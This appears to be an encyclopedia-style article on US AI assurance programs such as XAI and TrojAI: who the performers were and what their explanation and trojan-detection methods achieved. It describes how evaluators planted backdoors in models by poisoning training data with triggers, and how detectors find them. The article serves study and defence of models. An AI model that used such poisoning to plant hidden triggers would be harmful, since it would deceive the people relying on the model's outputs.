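# Defense prime contractors and large integrators as performers on AI assurance programs

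## How AI assurance programs are staffed and which firms take part

AI assurance is work that gives evidence that an AI system behaves as required, including under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Two US government research agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), run AI assurance programs and pay outside organizations to do the work. These organizations, known as performers, include universities, nonprofit institutes, chip makers, and companies that sell missiles. The role of the weapons companies can be confusing because they are usually called "primes", a word that has a second meaning in government contracts.

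DARPA is part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and grew out of the American reaction to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a presidential request of $5.039 billion for 2027. Acquisition Talk's *DARPA’s organization and approach to innovation* (2020) puts spending on a typical program at tens of millions of dollars over three to five years, which averages less than 1 percent of the agency's budget per year.

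IARPA is younger, dating from 2007. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and works for the intelligence agencies. It does not deploy technology itself but leaves that to those agencies, according to IARPA's *Our Mission*. Russell Miller has been its director since December 2025 and is leading it through a reorganization of ODNI, according to IARPA's *Leadership*.

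### What the programs try to assure

Explainability work is meant to give users the reasons behind a model's output so they can judge when to rely on the model and when to overrule it. Robustness work deals with adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model misread them. An attacker can also use a physical object. Intel gives the example of an "adversarial T-shirt" that confuses an AI system.

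Trojan detection looks for sabotage inside the model. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An adversary has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The classifier works correctly when no patch is present, so nobody has reason to suspect it.

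A learning-enabled vehicle is an aircraft, car or submarine in which some components learned their task from data. Assurance for such a vehicle means showing that the whole vehicle stays safe when one of those components encounters something new. Two later programs deal instead with machine values, specifically whether a system's choices match human judgment in medical triage and whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms.

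| Program | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable Artificial Intelligence, XAI (DARPA) | Announced 2016; scheduled for 2017–2021 | Learning systems whose decisions users can understand, appropriately trust and manage |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Announced 2017; work from 2018 | Continuing evidence that vehicles with learned components are safe |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, GARD (DARPA) | Announced 2019; work from 2020 | Defenses that hold against broad categories of adversarial input |
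| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, TrojAI (IARPA) | Announced 2019; began 2020; last test rounds late 2024 | Detection of trojans in finished models and, from 2022, their removal |
| In the Moment, ITM (DARPA) | Announced 2022 | Decision algorithms that align with human judgment where no answer is clearly right |
| Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, ASIMOV (DARPA) | Announced January 2024 | Quantitative benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military scenarios and the readiness of autonomous systems to face them |
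| Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, SABER (DARPA) | Announced 2025 | A team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems in order to assess them |

### How a program runs

A program starts with a program manager, a technical expert on a temporary appointment. IARPA will not begin a program without a manager to lead it, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity*, and IARPA's *Our Program Managers* says the manager sets the goals and writes the test criteria. DARPA's *Program Managers* says its managers typically serve less than five years, which can leave little time for more than one program. XAI, under David Gunning, ran almost five years from its announcement to its scheduled end. Some performers stay much longer. BBN, a research unit of the weapons company RTX, worked on XAI and later on In the Moment, and the software firm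 Kitware has worked on both of those and on ASIMOV.

The agency publishes the manager's idea as a broad agency announcement, a call for proposals that sets out a research problem and leaves the method to the bidders. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) is a representative example. It was released on August 10, 2016, with proposals due on November 1 and work to start the following May. DARPA wanted revolutionary advances and excluded research that would mainly bring evolutionary improvements. It outlined three routes to an explainable model: change a deep network so that it learns explainable features, use a type of model with a more readable structure, or probe a finished model from outside and build a simpler approximation of it. Bidders could also propose something completely different.

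An announcement usually splits the work into technical areas, and bidders choose where to compete. XAI had two areas. In the first, several teams would each build a learning system with an interface that explains its decisions to a user. In the second, at least one team would summarize the psychology of explanation for everyone else and then build a computational model to predict which explanations help people. Each proposal could address only one area, but an organization could submit separate proposals and win in both. DARPA kept the right to fund any number of the proposals, including none, or only part of one.

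Each award goes to a lead contractor, the performer that signs with the agency and pays the subcontractors. The lead contractor is also responsible for the required reports and other deliverables, which for XAI included monthly technical reports, monthly spending reports, slides after every review, source code, documentation and a final report. The subcontractors may do most of the research. In TrojAI, the team that Peraton led included researchers from Purdue University, the University of Massachusetts and Indiana University, according to the list of contributors in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

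Someone other than the performers has to test what they deliver. For XAI, the government supplied the evaluation team and took no proposals for that role. Developers would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose for the first 18 months, then work on common problems defined by the evaluator for the next 30. The evaluator was to measure each model's accuracy and whether its explanations helped people do a task, using existing machine learning methods and a plain interface as the baseline. TrojAI went further, with performers submitting detection software in self-contained packages that the evaluation team ran on withheld models before posting the results on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues call the withheld data crucial, and they also found that detectors easily overfitted to the training models available to performers.

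The last group is the intended users, who usually hold no award. XAI was meant to serve two kinds of user, an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. DARPA expects its performers to define a path into use and "transition partners" to carry out the implementation. Transition was a small part of the XAI plan. Performers were to budget for two extra trips to Washington in the final two years, for possible demonstrations and talks about transition.

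### Two meanings of "prime"

In contract language, the prime contractor is whoever signs the award. The cover sheet for XAI proposals had a line for the "Lead organization (prime contractor)" and another for its type. The choices were large business, small disadvantaged business, other small business, historically Black college or university, minority institution, other educational and other nonprofit. There was no separate category for defense companies. A university that signs an award is therefore the prime contractor, even if a weapons company works under it as a subcontractor.

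In the defense industry, "the primes" are large companies that sell major weapons and military systems to governments, such as RTX, Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Some, including Boeing and RTX, also sell a great deal to commercial aviation. These companies are called primes because they often hold the main contract for an aircraft or a missile, but the name also applies to them on projects where they don't. Calling the company that signs the main contract the "lead contractor" and the weapons company a "defense prime" avoids the ambiguity.

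An integrator combines parts that others made into one working system. A research contractor is a firm or nonprofit institute that earns most of its income from contract research. The four terms describe who signed the contract, what the company sells, what its task is, and how it earns its income, so one organization can fit several of them at once.

Squad X, a DARPA program outside AI assurance that linked unmanned air and ground systems to small infantry units, shows that a defense prime can also work as a subcontractor. According to Janes' *DARPA's Squad X programme adds BAE Systems for AI integration*, the lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave the research arm of BAE Systems, another defense prime, a $3.5 million contract to integrate AI and autonomy software. The term "integrator" fits BAE's role a little loosely, because BAE was integrating its own product.

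### The hard cases

BBN is the hardest organization to classify. It was founded in 1948, and Raytheon bought it in 2009. Raytheon merged with United Technologies in 2020, and the combined company took the name RTX in 2023. The laboratory therefore appears as "Raytheon BBN" in older program documents and "RTX BBN Technologies" in recent ones. Its daily business is contract research. In February 2026 it won a DARPA contract for algorithms that reconstruct the hidden geometry of objects from X-rays at distances approaching a kilometer (RTX, 2026). Three months later, RTX (2026) described a BBN communications project with Air Force and Army funding and high-frequency radio support from Collins Aerospace, another RTX business.

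BBN works as a research contractor but is owned by RTX, a defense prime. It belongs with RTX for questions about who profits or who could build a result into a military product, and the help from Collins shows that the corporate ties are real. But in how its researchers work and publish, BBN may have more in common with an independent institute such as SRI than with a missile manufacturer. The same is true of BAE Systems' research arm and the RTX Technology Research Center, a separate RTX laboratory that holds an ASIMOV contract.

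SRI is a nonprofit research institute in California that separated from Stanford University in 1970. It has no weapons business and no parent company. It led teams in both XAI and TrojAI, though it has never been a defense prime. PARC, the laboratory that Xerox founded, led a competing XAI team while Xerox still owned it, and Xerox donated PARC to SRI in 2023.

Charles River Analytics, a private company in Massachusetts, is a research contractor that led an XAI team. Kitware, a private company in New York State with a long record in open-source software, is also a research contractor. It lists XAI among its past work and won a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, but it did not lead any of the eleven XAI developer teams listed in the slides of Gunning, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*. A firm can be a lead contractor one year and a subcontractor the next, so the term "lead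 contractor" should be applied to individual awards, not to firms.

Calling Peraton Labs an integrator describes its parent company but is misleading about its work on TrojAI. The laboratory led a team that invented ways to find trojans, and did no integrating in the sense of the definition. Its parent, Peraton, sells technology services to US government agencies and assembles large systems for them. The laboratory came with Perspecta, a company that Peraton's owner, the private-equity firm Veritas Capital, bought in 2021 and merged into Peraton. The TrojAI final report still uses the older name in a heading, "Perspecta-IUB", for joint work with Indiana University Bloomington.

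Intel and ARM are commercial chip companies outside the defense industry. Intel describes itself as "the prime contractor" of a GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The term is accurate in its contractual sense, although Intel is not a weapons company. ARM led a TrojAI team with researchers from the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

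The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a nonprofit with ties to the University of California, Berkeley, also led a TrojAI team. It counts as academic for most purposes, though a table that separates universities from nonprofits would put it in a different row from the university researchers it works with.

The remaining participants are laboratories that the government pays to maintain. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has a similar status as a university-affiliated research center. All three served on the TrojAI evaluation team with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency.

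Federally funded centers serve as evaluators partly because the rules restrict them from bidding to do the research themselves. Under the XAI announcement, such a center could join a bid only if it showed that the private sector could not otherwise supply the work and provided a letter from its sponsor proving its eligibility. However, researchers from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several of these centers, helped build GARD's public testing tools, along with researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google Research and the University of Chicago, according to DARPA's *GARD*. The federally funded centers are not defense primes, even if much of their money comes from defense.

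### One claim, two answers

IARPA lists ARM, ICSI, Peraton and SRI as "Prime Performers" on TrojAI, where "prime" means any organization that held an award. None of the four is a weapons company. ARM designs chips, ICSI and SRI are nonprofit institutes, and Peraton is a government services company. The claim that primes ran TrojAI's technical work is therefore true of award holders but false of weapons companies.

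DARPA (2024) names seven performers on contract for ASIMOV: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. All seven, including the Australian university, are primes in the contractual sense, but only Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, the Swedish weapons maker, are primes in the industrial sense of large defense companies.

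Even with the right definition, a list of award holders can mislead because it leaves out the other members of their teams. Saab says it leads its ASIMOV team jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but of the two, only Saab is on DARPA's list, so a tally from that list would count a weapons company and miss a university. A similar tally for Squad X would miss BAE, a weapons company.

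Of the eleven XAI developer teams that Gunning names, only BBN's is led by a subsidiary of a weapons company, RTX. Whether a defense prime led any of the teams developing explainable AI therefore depends on whether BBN is classified as part of RTX or as a research contractor.

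## Firms as developers of methods: the explainable AI program

DARPA paid Charles River Analytics, BBN and SRI to invent ways for AI systems to explain themselves, and it expected each to test its methods on people. In the explainable AI (XAI) program, the three firms led three of the eleven developer teams, which worked from May 2017 until 2021. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition with the firm MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University, studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

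*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two problem areas. In data analytics, meant for intelligence analysts, a system labels images, video and text or answers questions about them. In autonomy, meant for operators, a system controls an agent, usually in a game or simulator. BBN and SRI worked only on analytics, while Charles River worked on both.

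The program judged an explanation by its effect on the user. The measures included users' satisfaction, whether they relied on the system at the right times, how well they did a task with it, and how good their "mental model" (their beliefs about how the system works) was. Researchers usually tested mental models by asking people to predict what the system would do. A person may like an explanation and report more trust in the system but still have no better idea of when it will fail. Prediction and task performance matter most for assurance, and the firms' results were weaker on those than on satisfaction and trust.

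### Charles River Analytics: experiments on a trained network

Charles River Analytics says its four-year contract for Causal Models to Explain Learning (CAMEL) was worth close to $8 million. Its partners on the project were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and the firm Roth Cognitive Engineering. The researchers experiment on a trained network by changing one factor in its situation, holding the rest constant and recording what happens to the output. After enough experiments, they can build a causal model, a graph showing which factors change the output and by how much.

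The hard part is choosing the factors. A network's working parts are neurons, but knowing that a certain neuron caused a detection explains little. For image classifiers, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, used autoencoders, small networks that compress a layer's activity into a few channels and then rebuild it. They trained the autoencoders so that the rebuilt activity still led to the same classification, with a penalty that pushed each channel toward smooth patches of the image that a person might recognize. They could then experiment on channels instead of neurons. They adjusted the balance between these aims by eye until the output seemed reasonable, so a channel is not guaranteed to match a human concept such as "head".

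An invented example shows why experiments are needed. A detector sorts 100 photographs into those with a pedestrian and those without. Heads and pavement tend to appear together: 40 photographs have both, 10 have only a head, 10 have only pavement and 40 have neither. The detector's users don't know that it ignores heads. It reports a pedestrian in 90 percent of the photographs with pavement and 10 percent of those without.

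Someone who only watches the detector will probably conclude that it looks for heads, because it reports a pedestrian in 37 of the 50 photographs with a head (74 percent) and in 13 of the 50 without one (26 percent). Of those 37 photographs, 36 have pavement and 1 does not.

Erasing every head, and nothing else, leaves the total unchanged at 50 detections, with 45 from the fifty photographs that have pavement and 5 from the other fifty. Pasting a head into every photograph also gives 50. But erasing all the pavement cuts the total to 10, and adding pavement to every photograph raises it to 90. The detections therefore depend on pavement, and heads only happen to appear with it.

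Harradon and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as P(output | do(x)) − P(output), where do(x) means the experimenter sets the factor to x. In the example, the effect of adding pavement is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the effect of removing it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and both effects for heads are zero. To score a factor's influence on decisions already made, they average its effects, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding value given the evidence. Of the 50 photographs in which the detector reported a pedestrian, 45 have pavement. The score for pavement is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.32, and the score for heads is 0.

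For the strategy game StarCraft II, the team used factors from the game, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. According to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page of the program's public software collection, the causal model was trained on several hundred episodes and was over 99 percent accurate on held-out data. The software then searches for changes to the factors that would have altered the agent's action and reports one in a sentence, such as that the agent would have moved to a different place if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

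Usually many changes would have altered the action, and the software has to pick one as the explanation. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate the problem with an example about dead flowers. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure counts as an explanation. The team found no general way to automate that judgment.

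### An agent with nothing to explain

CAMEL's most useful result for assurance may have come from a failure. The team first worked with an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanation software kept producing nonsense. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

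Druce and Niehaus's team removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply each time. The team compared the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy, so the only reason anyone could give for a move was that the agent had learned it.

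They then tested other learning algorithms and found the same kind of overfitting in all of them, though to different degrees. In CoinRun, a game that can vary its levels, they trained agents on 10,000 variants. DQN, the algorithm behind the Amidar agent, could then handle 80 percent of unfamiliar variants, and a newer algorithm, PPO2, could handle 90 percent. These tests revealed a weakness that ordinary game scores had not shown, before any user had read an explanation.

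### What CAMEL did for users

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave 18 people an interface for an agent playing the game Amidar, with explanations for some and not for others. The explanations showed how well the agent was estimating its future score, how far the current situation was from its training, and how it would perform if the board changed. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .058), although the researchers call it significant in the abstract. The reported p-value is consistent only with a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about .12.

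Acceptance was significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 compared with 2.67 without them. But the acceptance questions were mostly about whether the interface helped a person understand the agent, so the interface without explanations could be expected to score lower. The group with explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five. Explanations made no clear difference when participants had to predict how the agents would perform.

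The same pattern appeared with pedestrian detection. In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) tested 22 people and found more trust and acceptance but no better predictions. This is a bad combination for a safety tool, because people who trust a system more without understanding it better may rely on it when they shouldn't.

The StarCraft II study had a better design and a better result. Players defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had sabotaged the helper so that it failed in about a third of the attacks, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. Participants played alone, then with the helper, then with the helper again after studying CAMEL's explanations. The team found no significant improvement in understanding or scores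 before the explanations, but both improved afterward. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the area that triggered a failure.

This is the best evidence that CAMEL worked, but it has limits. The retrospective by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues gives no sample size. Participants saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the gain. They also had a guided tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and reflected on them. The helper's faults were neat rules about position, health and numbers, the kinds of factors that CAMEL's model contained, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to express.

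Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* moves from this game to the example of a small-unit leader deciding whether to rely on an unmanned ground vehicle. The study doesn't show that CAMEL would help with that decision. The Navy has since awarded the firm $3 million for related explanation tools, which the firm also illustrates with StarCraft II minigames.

### BBN: from showing explanations to using them

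BBN's Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS) answered questions about pictures, a task known as visual question answering. BBN's partners were the Georgia Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Texas at Austin. ExecutiveBiz's *Raytheon BBN to Develop AI Neural Network Under DARPA Program* (2018) quotes BBN's goal of giving people enough information that they "feel comfortable" with an answer. DARPA's goal of appropriate trust is stricter, because users should also be uneasy about wrong answers.

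EQUAS was to explain its answers in several ways. It matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that it could list both as reasons for labeling an object a bicycle. It also highlighted the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer, retrieved similar cases from its training data and gave reasons for rejecting other answers.

The effects on users were disappointing. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) reports that fixed explanations helped people estimate the system's overall competence but helped them only slightly to predict whether it would succeed on a particular example.

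One of the project's studies used explanations to teach people to tell similar birds apart. When a learner chose the wrong species, the software highlighted a region of the picture and a matching region in a picture of the other species. It chose regions that, if swapped, would push the classifier toward the other answer. Learners who saw these comparisons scored 78.77 percent on a later test, compared with 74.29 percent for those who saw ordinary heat maps and 71.09 percent for those who were told only that they were wrong. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the comparisons were more effective.

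The original paper, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* by Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), is much more cautious. Its 26 participants were all graduate students in machine learning. The advantage over no explanation reached only 87 percent confidence, short of the usual 95, and the advantage over heat maps reached 51 percent. Goyal and colleagues called for further study, a caveat that BBN's retrospective leaves out. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) adds that the unusual training task probably put the other methods at a disadvantage in the test. A further trial with nine people who knew no machine learning, too few for a firm conclusion, found a larger gap, 72.4 percent against 61.7.

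BBN got a statistically firmer result with four rules that its team wrote by hand after studying a question-answering system's mistakes. According to the rules, for example, the system is almost always right about sports, animals and locations, and almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers. In a test, about 200 people predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Those who saw the rules were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for those who didn't. The improvement was statistically significant but only 2.5 percentage points, even though the rules were simple and stayed on the screen.

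Explanations were more useful to the system itself. In one experiment, people marked the important regions in 6 percent of the training pictures, and the team trained a question-answering model to rely on those regions. The model's accuracy was 46.73 percent on a test designed to penalize guessing from the wording of the question, compared with 41.17 percent for existing approaches built on the same base model. In another experiment, a model that compared the explanations for its competing answers gained 1.2 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the base model.

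The team also tried explanation as a two-way exchange. A navigation agent showed people five routes it might take to carry out an instruction, and they picked one. Their choices raised its score for following instructions from 60.2 to 69.0 percent, and perfect choices would have raised it to 84.6. In a similar attempt with image detectors, online workers chose the right feature to suppress 38 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate of chance, but their mistakes lowered accuracy enough that the average score barely changed.

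### SRI: attention maps and edited pictures

SRI also worked with the University of Toronto, the University of Guelph and the University of California, San Diego on systems that answer questions about pictures. Its models used attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of a picture more weight than others when computing an answer. An attention map displays those weights as a heat map, so a user can check whether the system focused on a sensible part of the picture.

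In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a version of Twenty Questions to test whether such maps help with a task. The system picks a secret image from a set of similar ones, and the player has to identify it by asking questions, knowing that some answers will be wrong. In the controlled version, 69 online workers played 1,469 games. Players won 69.3 percent of games with explanations, against a baseline of 61.2 percent. The gap between the same groups' games with and without explanations was about 5 points.

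Most of that benefit came from showing how the system answered related questions. Attention maps alone had no statistically significant effect, and players could do worse with explanations they rated unhelpful than with no explanation.

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a visual question answering system would answer correctly. One group of 15 saw no explanations, and five other groups of 15 saw different kinds. Explanations clearly improved predictions when the system was wrong (p < .0001) but not when it was right (p = .061). This is encouraging, because an assurance tool is meant to catch errors. The results are probably less statistically significant than they look, because the 10,513 trials came from only 90 people and trials from the same person are not independent.

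A later SRI paper, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), found that attention maps often mislead users because a model can attend to the right part of a picture and still give the wrong answer. The team added "error maps", which highlight regions where the model tends to make mistakes, and reported an expected 30 percent improvement over baselines in users' understanding of when the model is correct.

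SRI's counterfactual explanations show users how editing a picture affects the software's answer. If someone asks what sport a tennis player is playing, the software erases the racket, fills in the background and shows the new answer. If the answer is still tennis, the racket may not have mattered. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021), people who had seen two such edits correctly predicted whether a third would change the answer 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent without them.

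The paper's harder test was to predict whether the system would be right about a completely different picture. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, and the average gives equal weight to the system's right and wrong answers.

| What users saw beforehand | When the system was right | When it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | 70.4 | 45.6 | 58.0 |
| Random pictures and questions | 78.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
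| Edits guided by human attention data | 73.1 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Edits guided by the system's own attention | 77.2 | 42.8 | 60.0 |
| Real pictures with a different answer | 85.9 | 43.8 | 64.9 |

The paper concludes that counterfactuals beat random examples, but the average scores for the best two kinds were only 1.5 and 2.6 points higher. Real pictures had the highest average because they made users better at recognizing correct answers, but users who saw them were slightly worse at spotting errors than people who saw no examples. Only the edits guided by human data clearly helped users spot errors, and those require people to mark the important parts of each picture first. The fully automatic version, the cheapest to use at scale, did worse than random examples.

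### The university teams

University-led teams had mixed results too. In an Oregon State University experiment, 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is responding to, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both had significantly better mental models of the agent than those who saw neither, and no type of explanation was clearly best overall. The Oregon State team later had more success with a structured procedure for reviewing the agent's decisions, which made people better at finding flaws in its reasoning.

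The team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied systems that give explanations and also accept advice from users. It found that letting users advise a system raised their trust beyond the level that explanations alone achieved. BBN's experiments with two-way explanation suggest a similar effect, though higher trust isn't evidence that the trust is deserved.

### The program's own verdict

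David Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek reviewed the program in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021). Gunning and Turek had managed the program, Vorm had led the evaluation, and Wang had supported DARPA as a contractor. They were therefore judging their own work, but they were fairly frank about what went wrong.

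The review counted about 12,700 participants in the program's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video, and the other 10,800 took part on their own, often on paid online platforms. The review found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. It also reported evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, although the program had initially assumed a trade-off between explainability and performance. BBN's training experiments fit that finding.

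The psychology team never delivered its computational model, which the review calls "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation might affect a user's understanding, performance and trust. These helped the developers design their experiments, but without a predictive model, the developers still had to test each explanation on people.

The evaluators also dropped the planned common test problems because they decided that exploring many approaches in many domains would be more valuable. In the final year, the Naval Research Laboratory scored each user study on its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score meant that a team had run a sound experiment, regardless of the results.

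This change makes it impossible to say whether firms or universities produced better explanations. BBN's 2.5-point gain on picture questions and Oregon State's result in a strategy game used different tasks, participants and measures. Even BBN and SRI, which both worked on questions about pictures, used different models and experiments. The original plan would have allowed at least a rough ranking within each problem area. The wider range of studies gave DARPA less evidence for choosing whom to hire, though it may have taught the agency more about explanation.

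Teams with mixed expertise did best, according to the review, especially those that combined computer science with experimental psychology or human-computer interaction. This is plausible, and Charles River's progress from questionnaires to a demanding team task is a good example of what such a mix can do. But there was no common test, so the finding rests on the managers' judgment. It also compares disciplines rather than employers, and the firms' teams included many academics. Georgia Tech researchers worked on BBN's bird study, and a doctoral student at San Diego was the lead author of two of SRI's papers.

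### Explanations since the program ended

The systems these teams explained are now badly out of date. SRI's 2020 model, for instance, could only choose from a list of 3,000 answers. Effect sizes measured on such a model are a poor guide to those on current ones, though the difference between liking an explanation and learning from it probably still applies.

Recent work has not settled whether explanations help. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) argues that people need something like team training before they can work well with an AI agent, and that explanation methods often lack an interface for providing it. CAMEL's tutorials and Oregon State's review procedure were early attempts to provide such training.

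*CausalXRL* (2026) takes an approach very close to CAMEL's. It learns a causal model of a trained agent and uses it to explain the agent's behavior. The method predicted behavior well in four standard test environments, and experts found it useful for interpreting the agents' strategies. However, there were too few experts for a statistical comparison, so the evidence that it benefits users is only exploratory. The method also has trouble scaling to the hundreds of variables that an industrial system might involve.

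## Firms as heads of university teams: the trojan detection program

Unlike XAI, which gave up a common test, TrojAI tested every detector on the same hidden models, so a company's score can be compared directly with a university's. This makes the program useful for finding out whether the organizations that signed the contracts did research themselves or mostly managed the universities under them.

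IARPA briefed potential bidders in February 2019, published its announcement in May and took proposals until July 25. It planned two years of work, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), but later extended the program. The four lead contractors, ARM, ICSI, Peraton Labs and SRI, competed against one another.

### The test

The evaluation team made its own trojans, usually by poisoning the training data. It added a trigger, such as a small polygon on a road sign, to some examples and changed their labels, so that the model learned to connect the trigger with a wrong answer. Over the whole program, the team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

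Most rounds had three sets of models. Teams could download the training set and see which models had trojans. The test set stayed on NIST's servers, where a team could submit a new detector about every 12 hours. The evaluation team used the holdout set, which also stayed hidden, to check whether anyone was tuning a detector to the test set through repeated submissions. Detectors ran on isolated machines with no internet connection, and no researcher could step in if one crashed. Anyone could enter, though IARPA attracted fewer outsiders than it had hoped.

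In the first round, in June 2020, teams received 1,000 image classifiers to learn from. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models. Some supplied only one clean model and one trojaned model. IARPA wanted detectors that could work on an unfamiliar model without hundreds of similar examples.

Each detector gave the probability that a model had a trojan. The program first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A perfect detector scores 0, one that always gives 50 percent scores 0.69, and a team needed a score below about 0.35 to pass an early round. Teams then spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for example by never giving 0 or 1, which did not help them find trojans.

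The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.1. It correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

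### Who did the work

The author list and headings of the program's final report show a very uneven division of labor.

| Lead contractor | University partners | Work that the report credits to each |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | California San Diego; Maryland, Baltimore County | San Diego: a weight-analysis detector and two methods for removing trojans |
| ICSI | None listed | ICSI: detectors based on weight statistics |
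| Peraton Labs | Purdue; Massachusetts; Indiana | Purdue and Massachusetts: trigger inversion for images, text, object detectors and language models. Indiana: weight analysis and a theory of what makes trojans detectable. Peraton: rejection of suspicious inputs. Peraton and Indiana: a removal method |
| SRI | Boston; Stony Brook | SRI: weight analysis, trigger inversion and removal. Boston: analysis of which inputs matter, filtering of inputs and network repair |

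ARM's name does not appear on any method in the report's headings. ICSI, by contrast, was a lead contractor with no listed partners and did its own research. The headings are imperfect evidence of who did the work, since one of the better weight-analysis methods has no team name and the SRI sections probably include work by Stony Brook.

### Weight analysis

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. Planting a trojan changes some of them, and weight analysis involves checking for signs of those changes without running the network on any input.

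ICSI computed simple statistics for each layer's weights, including the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. It added measures of the layer's overall size and structure, such as its rank (the number of independent rows) and its singular values, which show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A conventional classifier then learned from known examples which combinations of statistics were associated with trojans. The software was fast, checking every model in one malware round in about ten minutes.

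San Diego's detector needs only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each possible answer. A trojaned network has to give the attacker's chosen answer for almost any input that contains the trigger, so large positive weights build up in that answer's row. The team added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test to the sums, which divides the gap between an outlier and its nearest neighbor by the range. If five rows add up to 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30, Q is (30 − 11) / (30 − 9), or about 0.90, and the last row looks suspicious.

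The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one model may not correspond to the 500th in another. The unnamed team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing models. On small digit-recognition networks from an outside competition, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one group of TrojAI image classifiers, it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80. Those models typically began as copies of the same pre-trained network, so their weights already lined up and sorting removed useful information.

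SRI worked out a more general solution. It asked what form a function must take if reordering its inputs can never change the result. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, and counting terms up to the second order, the answer is:

f = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

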